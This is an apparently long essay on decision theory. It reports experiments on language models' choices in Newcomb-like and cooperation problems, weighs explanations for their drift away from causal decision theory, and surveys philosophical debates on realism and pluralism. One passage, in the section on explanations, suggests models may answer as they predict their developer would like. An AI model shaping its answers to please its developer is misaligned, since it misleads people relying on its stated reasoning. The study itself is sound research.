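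The models' written reasoning also suggests that they weren't cooperating out of kindness, which could lead even a CDT agent to cooperate. The reasoning nearly always mentioned the model's own payoff and seldom the players' total. At high similarity, up to 96% of the reasoning samples included the idea that similar reasoners will choose alike. Kundu and colleagues also cite an experiment in which models' cooperation depended on whether they expected the other player to reason as they did, not on whether it was the same model. EDT and FDT could both explain that result.

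But several models cooperated when they had no good evidence of similarity. Kundu and colleagues sometimes told the models that the score came from comparing random die rolls or coin tosses. Such a score is no evidence of the other player's move, so EDT recommends defecting. Gemini and Claude Haiku cooperated anyway. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly recognised that the score was noise, but even they cooperated some of the time when it reached 100%. Gemini, Grok and Qwen also cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable. Some of what looks like evidential reasoning is probably a response to the word "similarity".

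The experiment provides little evidence about capability, because nine models are too few to show a trend and several of them are small and cheap. More reasoning effort did bring the models' choices closer to an expected-value calculation that accounts for similarity, which fits what Anthropic found when its models reasoned for longer.

### Five explanations for the trend

The trend away from CDT would matter most to the argument for convergence if better reasoning explained it. In that case, the trend should appear at every company, whatever text its models learned from, and models should reject CDT more firmly when they think for longer. The evidence fits these predictions fairly well, although the correlation is weaker for OpenAI's models. A bigger problem for this explanation is that most of the decision theorists in the 2020 survey favoured taking two boxes. Anyone who thinks expertise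 leads models away from CDT has to explain why it hasn't done the same for people.

The models may instead have learned their views from the writing of particular communities. FDT and UDT developed largely on LessWrong and nearby forums, and a model trained on a lot of that writing would be likely to name them, as Fable 5 does. Some readers of the August results suspected that Anthropic had been training more on LessWrong, or on text influenced by it. This might explain why the trend is so tight among Anthropic's models, but other companies' models would need to have been trained on similar text, since the overall correlation barely changes without Anthropic's models. The effect of extra thinking time doesn't rule this out, because more thinking also gives a model more opportunity to recall text from its training.

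A developer could separate these two explanations by training pairs of models at several sizes, one on the usual text and the other on the same text with all discussion of decision theory removed. Both would be given neutral definitions of the theories before answering. If only the models trained on the discussions rejected CDT, that training would be the likely cause. If both kinds rejected it, and the larger ones more often, that would be much better evidence for reasoning than anything available now. A cheaper test would use unfamiliar problems where the well-known answer is wrong according to both EDT and FDT, as one-boxing is with the $1,001 prize.

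If models defer to others, their answers should depend on whose opinion they have in mind. Fable 5's switch to one box when told to ignore philosophers fits this, but it suggests that deference to philosophers pushes models towards CDT, so that kind of deference can't explain the general trend. Deference to a developer might. One suggestion is that Claude models predict what Anthropic would like them to answer, and more capable models may be better at that. The instruction to ignore philosophers could also influence the answer in another way. Since most specialists take two boxes, a model could infer that the user wants the other answer. In a fairer experiment, some prompts would tell the model to ignore philosophers, some would tell it to ignore internet forums, and some would tell it that its developer prefers CDT. If better reasoning were the main cause of the trend, the most capable models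 should change their answers least across these prompts.

Distillation, which means training one model on another's output, could spread an attitude from company to company. Some readers wondered whether Chinese developers' models had acquired theirs from Claude in this way. Distillation can't explain how the attitude first arose, but it would make agreement between companies weaker evidence than it looks, because their models would not have reached the same view independently. A model distilled from Claude should share Claude's odd mistakes as well as its general leaning. For example, Opus 4.7 chose the equivalent of refusing to smoke on one DTBench question where FDT and EDT (with Eells's argument) both recommend smoking. If other companies' models made the same unusual choices more often than their overall scores would predict, those choices would probably have a common source.

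Another possible cause is that companies increasingly train models in groups. One reader of the August results thought this the most likely cause, and noted that most such training doesn't set the models against each other. The effect should depend on the scoring, since rewarding each answer for beating its copies moved Kimi K2.6 the other way, towards CDT. If joint rewards mainly teach models to cooperate, the shift should be larger on questions about copies and teammates than on questions about boxes and predictors. A company could check by running DTBench on saved versions of one model from before and after its group training. Testing a version that had only learned to predict text would show whether the attitude was already there, in which case group training could not have started it.

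## Is the choice between stable decision theories a matter of fact, of values, or arbitrary?

More than one decision theory may survive reflection. An agent that follows UDT seems to have no reason to replace it, and neither does an agent that follows Son-of-CDT, the procedure a causal agent would install in itself. Yet the two agents act differently when a prediction is based on an old copy of the agent's code. If both theories are stable, an ideal agent could end up with either. One of them might still be correct, and an agent that settled on the other would then have made a mistake it will never notice. Or the agents might differ as people with different tastes do, without either being wrong. The idea of a rational choice may also be too vague to determine which theory is correct.

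### More like values, or more like priors?

In an online thread that Eli Tyre started, one participant wrote that decision theory is "probably more like values than empirical beliefs", because there is no reason to expect sufficiently intelligent beings to converge on the same one. The participant's evidence was that CDT agents and EDT agents would rewrite themselves into different things.

Another participant found this extremely unlikely and asked whether greater intelligence doesn't reliably lead agents to cooperate with their copies. A CDT agent would rewrite itself to cooperate, but only with copies whose actions its commitment can causally affect. The critic granted that convergence is incomplete, but answered that Bayesian priors "only converge in classes" too. There may be several classes of decision theory, with agents converging within each, but the critic guessed that all actual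 minds will belong to one class.

A bent coin shows how this works for priors. Before any tosses, one person expects heads 50% of the time and another expects it 83% of the time. After they watch 1,000 tosses, 300 of which land heads, the first expects heads 30% of the time and the second 31%, assuming typical priors of this kind. A third person began certain that the coin was fair, which means she gave every other bias a probability of zero. She still expects heads 50% of the time, and no number of tosses will change her estimate.

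The analogy holds only if something can settle the choice between decision theories as the tosses settle the first two people's disagreement. Payoffs can't settle it. A causal agent and an evidential agent who watch 1,000 rounds of Newcomb's problem will agree about what one-boxers and two-boxers earn, and about what anyone would have earned by choosing differently after the prediction. The two theories predict the same observations and differ only about what to do, so no observation favours either. Bales likewise argues in *Richness and rationality* that the greater wealth of one-boxers does not resolve the debate.

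Self-modification brings the agents closer together, but unlike evidence, it eventually stops doing so. Another 1,000 tosses would bring the first two people closer still, whereas Son-of-CDT never changes how it treats old scans. The disagreement may matter less in practice as old scans go out of date, but it won't fade for correlations with distant agents that the successor can never affect.

The remaining possibility is that argument settles the choice. A good argument can change someone's mind about Newcomb's problem, but philosophers have argued about it since 1969 and remain divided, and many of their arguments rest on judgements about cases. In an exchange on DiGiovanni's forum page, a supporter of FDT agreed that intuitions about particular problems motivate its picture of choice, and added that those intuitions are very convincing, though they don't convince most specialists. If intuitions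 are the evidence here, agents with different intuitions have different evidence, and there is no reason to expect them to settle on the same theory.

The comparison with values has a weakness too. People with different values rank outcomes differently, but a CDT agent and an EDT agent in Newcomb's problem both want the money and rank all four outcomes in the same order. They could still want different things if they care about how they choose, and a reader of *Decision Theory Anti-realism* points out that agents can have such preferences. An agent might hate to leave $1,000 behind, for example, and its decision theory would then be one of its values. But most causal theorists don't defend two-boxing that way. They think the one-boxer has made a mistake about how to get what she wants.

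### What makes a choice rational, and what to build

Part of the dispute comes from using "decision theory" to mean both a standard for what makes a choice rational and a procedure that an agent uses to choose. Someone can accept CDT as the standard without wanting any agent to use it as a procedure.

Building an agent is itself a choice, so if a predictor will scan the finished agent, a causal theorist should build a one-boxer, just as a CDT agent would turn itself into one. An evidentialist or a supporter of UDT should also build a one-boxer. In one online debate, a participant who leans towards CDT opposed building AI systems that consistently act on it, and didn't know of any other supporter of CDT who wanted to build them.

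Moral philosophers are used to standards like this, which they call self-effacing. Many utilitarians think that the right act is the one with the best consequences, but that people who calculate the consequences of everything they do will get worse results. Few philosophers think this refutes utilitarianism. MacAskill used the same distinction between a standard and a procedure when he criticised FDT in 2019. He suggested that FDT's supporters are mostly looking for the best procedure, whereas CDT and EDT are standards for judging single acts, so it is odd to compare them as rivals.

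Many supporters of FDT deny that they are answering a different question. The philosopher Preston Greene describes a "success-first" approach, on which decision theorists should test rules by how well they bring about what is valuable, much as pharmaceutical scientists test drugs. On this approach, the best procedure determines which acts are rational. Its defenders add that the rules of arithmetic are the same for a person and a calculator, so the rules of good choice shouldn't depend on whether a brain or a machine is choosing.

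Underlying this are two requirements that both sound reasonable, that a standard should endorse its own use and that it should never recommend an act that is certain to make things worse. The causal standard fails the first requirement, and the updateless standard fails the second in MacAskill's bomb case. Demski replies that nobody should pose a decision problem without some account of how agents come to face it, but a causal theorist thinks that how the agent got there no longer matters once it can see the bomb. One participant in the online debate suggested that there may be no perfect standard of choice, just as the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting system for ranking candidates can meet every condition one would want.

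The agreement about what to build ends when the builder can't affect the other agents. A supporter of FDT gave the example of a woman who turns herself into Son-of-CDT at the age of 20 and later votes in a group that does best if its members coordinate. The supporter said she will consider similarities that arose after the change, such as those from a summer spent discussing voting theory with the others, but not those from a shared childhood. The participant who leaned towards CDT thought she would ignore both, since changing herself doesn't change her friends. Whether she ignores the later similarities depends on how they arose. If her new way of thinking influences her friends that summer, adopting it changes their votes, which a CDT builder would count in its favour. If they all just read the same book, adopting it affects nobody else's vote, so she will ignore the similarity even though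 it is recent. An evidential builder would take all of these similarities into account, including those from childhood.

### Could one theory be correct even if agents never reach it?

A realist holds that one standard of rational choice is correct whether or not anyone arrives at it. On this view, stability is a poor test of correctness. A program that adds 7 and 5 to get 13, and whose self-check always accepts the result, would be stable but wrong.

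This kind of realism doesn't require realism about values. Dai's *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives* describes six views. In the first, there are facts about which preferences, prior and decision theory an agent should have, and most civilisations that spread between galaxies discover them. In the fifth, there are still facts about rationality but none about what to value, and what a person wants after reflection might even depend on whether she had a cup of coffee first. Only in the sixth are there no facts about rationality either. As an example, Dai says that no decision theory does better than every other in every situation, and that there is no obvious or widely accepted way to determine which one wins overall.

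A realist can accept the first half of that illustration, since she never claimed that the correct theory always gets the best results. But she needs to explain how anyone could find out which theory is correct. One reader of Dai's post wondered how evolution could lead creatures to facts about what they ought to do, and another answered that it does so "the same way it elicits physical facts". That is doubtful for decision theory. Misjudging where a cliff ends is dangerous under almost any conditions, but whether a creature benefits from cooperating with similar creatures depends on whom it meets. Our intuitions about the twin dilemma may therefore reflect our ancestors' circumstances more than any fact about rationality.

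*Decision Theory Anti-realism* denies that there is a fact about which decision theory is better. It lists eight precise questions that people might mean when they ask which theory is better. One of these, which favours CDT, is what would happen if a miracle overrode the agent's programming at the moment of choice. Others favour EDT. The essay argues that once someone has picked a question, there is nothing left to debate. On this view, the choice need not be arbitrary, because a person's purpose can give them good reason to prefer one of the questions.

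A commenter on the essay answered with a comparison to chemistry. Before the discovery of elements and molecules, people had many ways of thinking about materials, each useful for cooking, metalworking or distilling, and it might have seemed that none was best. Then modern chemistry did far better than all of them. Decision theory has made this kind of progress before, with probability theory and the Nash equilibrium, and the commenter expects more. Another reader objected that the comparison works only if decision theory is a tool for building useful agents or making predictions, while most people who argue about Newcomb's problem seem to think they are disputing a fact about rationality. This is a good objection, but a future theory could also show that the old question was confused, and then realists and anti-realists might both lose interest in it.

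### Indeterminate permission

One position between realism and its denial appeals to indeterminacy. A man with thinning hair may be neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald. Some philosophers explain this with sharpenings, which are precise ways of drawing the line that fit how people use the word. If he counts as bald on some sharpenings but not others, it is indeterminate whether he is bald. *A Decision Theory for Imprecise Probabilities* applies this idea to agents who have a set of probability functions instead of one. An act is determinately permissible if every function in the set permits it and determinately impermissible if none does. If only some permit it, it is indeterminate whether the act is permissible.

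*Decision-Theoretic Pluralism* (Bales, 2018) treats EDT and CDT each as a sharpening of rational permission, meaning a way to make that notion precise. It is determinate that the traveller in the umbrella example may carry her umbrella, because both theories permit it. In Newcomb's problem the theories disagree, so it is indeterminate whether she may take one box and whether she may take two. This would explain why able people have disagreed for so long without supposing that half of them are confused. But someone has to decide which theories count as sharpenings. If UDT is one, it is also indeterminate whether a person may pay the predictor in the counterfactual mugging, which both EDT and CDT forbid.

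Bales (2018) asks in a separate paper how a verdict of indeterminacy can guide choice. An agent's choices can together leave her worse off if she follows the natural rule that, when no option is determinately permissible, she may take any option that at least one sharpening permits. Suppose a predictor has forecast which boxes she will end up with. She takes only the opaque box, as EDT permits. Someone unexpectedly offers her the transparent box for $10, and she buys it, as CDT permits. She now has both boxes but $10 less than if she had taken both at the start, which would have been better according to both theories.

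Nozick, who first published Newcomb's problem, later proposed a form of pluralism that gives more definite advice. He thought causal and evidential reasons both matter, and that an agent should weight each and add them up. The weights measure how much each kind of reason matters, not how likely each theory is to be correct. An agent with fixed weights will one-box when the evidential stakes are large enough and two-box when the causal stakes are. But two agents could choose different weights, and Nozick's view would then need some further fact to determine which of them was right.

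### Betting on a theory

An agent who thinks there is one correct theory but isn't sure which it is still has to act. *The Evidentialist's Wager* (MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues) argues that an altruistic agent in this position should usually do what EDT recommends, even if she thinks CDT is much more likely to be correct.

Their main example is Newcomb's problem with a 99% reliable predictor and doses of a cure for a fatal disease instead of money. The transparent box contains one dose and the opaque box contains ten or none. By EDT's calculation, one-boxing saves 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 lives on average and two-boxing saves 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 11 = 1.1, so one-boxing is ahead by 8.8 lives. By CDT's calculation, two-boxing is ahead by one life. If the agent weights each difference by her credence in the theory, she should one-box when her credence in EDT is above about 10%. If her credence is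 1%, she should take both boxes, because 0.01 × 8.8 = 0.088 lives is less than 0.99 × 1 = 0.99.

But the universe is probably very large, and many people in it may resemble her and face similar choices. EDT treats her one-boxing as evidence that they will one-box too, so their patients also count. CDT leaves those patients out because she can't affect what the other people do. Suppose her one-boxing raises the probability that each of 1,025 such people will one-box by one percentage point. The stakes for EDT rise to 8.8 × (1 + 0.01 × 1,025) = 99 lives, and her 1% credence in EDT exactly balances her 99% credence in CDT. If there are any more such people, she should one-box. MacAskill and colleagues cite an estimate that Earth alone could support 10 million billion future lives.

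Their case for weighing the theories at all rests partly on examples. If the transparent box is empty, CDT is indifferent between the options and EDT strongly favours one-boxing, so it seems clear that even someone who is 90% confident in CDT should one-box. If the transparent box contains $980,000 and the opaque one $1,000,000 or nothing, EDT is indifferent and the same person should clearly take both. A pluralist like Bales can also explain these two verdicts, since in each case exactly one option is permissible on both sharpenings. He has more trouble explaining a second pair of cases. When the opaque box may hold a million doses of the cure and the transparent one holds a stick of gum, most people feel they should leave the gum. When the transparent box holds a million doses, and the opaque one may hold a million doses and the gum, most people feel they should take both. EDT recommends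 one box in both cases and CDT recommends two, so neither theory explains why the stakes should matter.

Weighing 8.8 lives against one life also assumes that a life counts equally under both theories. Such comparisons are notoriously difficult between moral theories, but the assumption is reasonable here because EDT and CDT both take the agent's values as given and differ only in the probabilities they use. Weighing the stakes in this way doesn't always favour EDT. MacAskill and colleagues imagine an agent who is playing for charity, with an evil twin who faces the same problem for half as much money and will spend the winnings on undoing her work. The twin's choice will match hers, so his presence halves the stakes under EDT, from $9,600 to $4,800, while the stakes under CDT stay at $10,000.

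The wager would also change if most of the people correlated with the agent tended to do the opposite of what she does, because EDT itself would then recommend two-boxing. But MacAskill and colleagues think that someone with no reason to consider herself special should expect more people like her than unlike her. A more general worry is that the argument works even for absurdly small credences, and some people distrust any argument in which a tiny credence in a huge payoff decides everything. With a billion people correlated at the one-point level, the stakes for EDT are about 88 million lives, and a credence in EDT of one in ten million is enough. In an infinite universe, any credence above zero may be enough. Comparing infinite totals requires a further rule, though, and the one MacAskill and colleagues use conflicts with the principle that a world is better if it is better for someone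 and worse for nobody.

If the wager works, altruists who disagree about which theory is correct could still act alike in many cases. It applies to FDT as well as EDT because both are sensitive to what similar agents do, so it gives little help in choosing between them. It also gives a purely selfish agent no reason to abandon CDT.

### Who weighs the weighing?

A rule for weighing decision theories is a second-order decision theory. An agent who is unsure which first-order theory is correct should presumably be unsure about the second-order rule too, and then she needs a third-order rule. MacAskill and colleagues call this regress a major challenge and assume for the sake of argument that it has a solution.

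The regress matters because different rules give different answers. One alternative to weighing is My Favourite Theory, on which the agent follows the theory she finds most likely. Suppose she is 99% confident in CDT, and the stakes are one life if CDT is right and 10,000 lives if EDT is right. Under My Favourite Theory, she takes both boxes. Under weighing, she takes one, since 0.01 × 10,000 = 100 lives is far more than 0.99 × 1 = 0.99. Now suppose she is 80% confident in My Favourite Theory and 20% confident in weighing. If she uses My Favourite Theory to choose between the rules, she two-boxes. If she weighs the rules, she one-boxes, because weighing's advantage of about 99 lives counts for 0.2 × 99, or about 20, against 0.8 × 1 for My Favourite Theory. Each rule supports its own answer, just as each stable decision theory does.

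She might find a direct argument against one of the rules. Gustafsson's *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* argues that when someone is uncertain about morality, My Favourite Theory can recommend a series of choices that is worse than the opposite choices according to every moral theory they give any credence to. That is a good reason for her to have less confidence in My Favourite Theory, but it doesn't bring her confidence to zero, so the regress remains.

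### Leaving the question to the agent

Dai suggests that an advanced AI system could settle the matter by doing philosophy rather than by consulting its present decision theory. A CDT agent that chooses a decision procedure by calculating the causal consequences of installing it arrives at Son-of-CDT. If the agent could instead ask which theory is correct and follow the arguments, it might reach a different theory, as a person can give up two-boxing without first working out that the change will make her richer. Any theory that people come up with now may have flaws that other agents could exploit, so Dai would want a superhuman system to spend its effort on philosophy and put little into acting on any particular decision theory until its philosophical reasoning led it to do so.

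In 2012, Yudkowsky described himself as "publicly and repeatedly skeptical" of plans to have an AI answer philosophical questions that its makers couldn't answer themselves. He didn't think this was impossible in principle. But he argued that philosophical problems are hard because nobody knows what procedure would give the right answer, not because they are well-defined calculations too long for a human mind. He thought someone who knew the procedure could probably get the answer with fairly little computing power. He compared such plans to a program that supposedly needs a thousand years of processor time to solve the problem of free will.

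This is a strong objection to anyone who claims to know that a particular program will get philosophy right. It is weaker against the idea that a system might reason well without such a guarantee, since people have made some philosophical progress without knowing how. *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* adds that so few people have thought seriously about how philosophy works that easy discoveries may remain. But a mistake would be hard to catch, because there is no equivalent of a proof checker for an argument about Newcomb's problem. Dai shares this concern, and in a conversation with Forethought, a research organisation, he discusses whether AI systems' philosophical competence will lag dangerously behind their skill in coding, mathematics and science.

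Dai worries less that a system would choose CDT than that it would make a subtler mistake, such as spending too long simulating another agent and so losing a commitment race. An agent that stops to do philosophy before committing runs the same risk.

Philosophical reasoning is also not guaranteed to lead every agent to the same decision theory. An agent needs some way of judging arguments before it can begin, and if there is no single right way to do philosophy, agents that judge arguments differently may reach different theories. The participant in Tyre's thread who compared decision theory to values concluded from the comparison that developers might be able to build AI systems that avoid acting on any decision theory people might reject on reflection, and that help people work out which one they accept.
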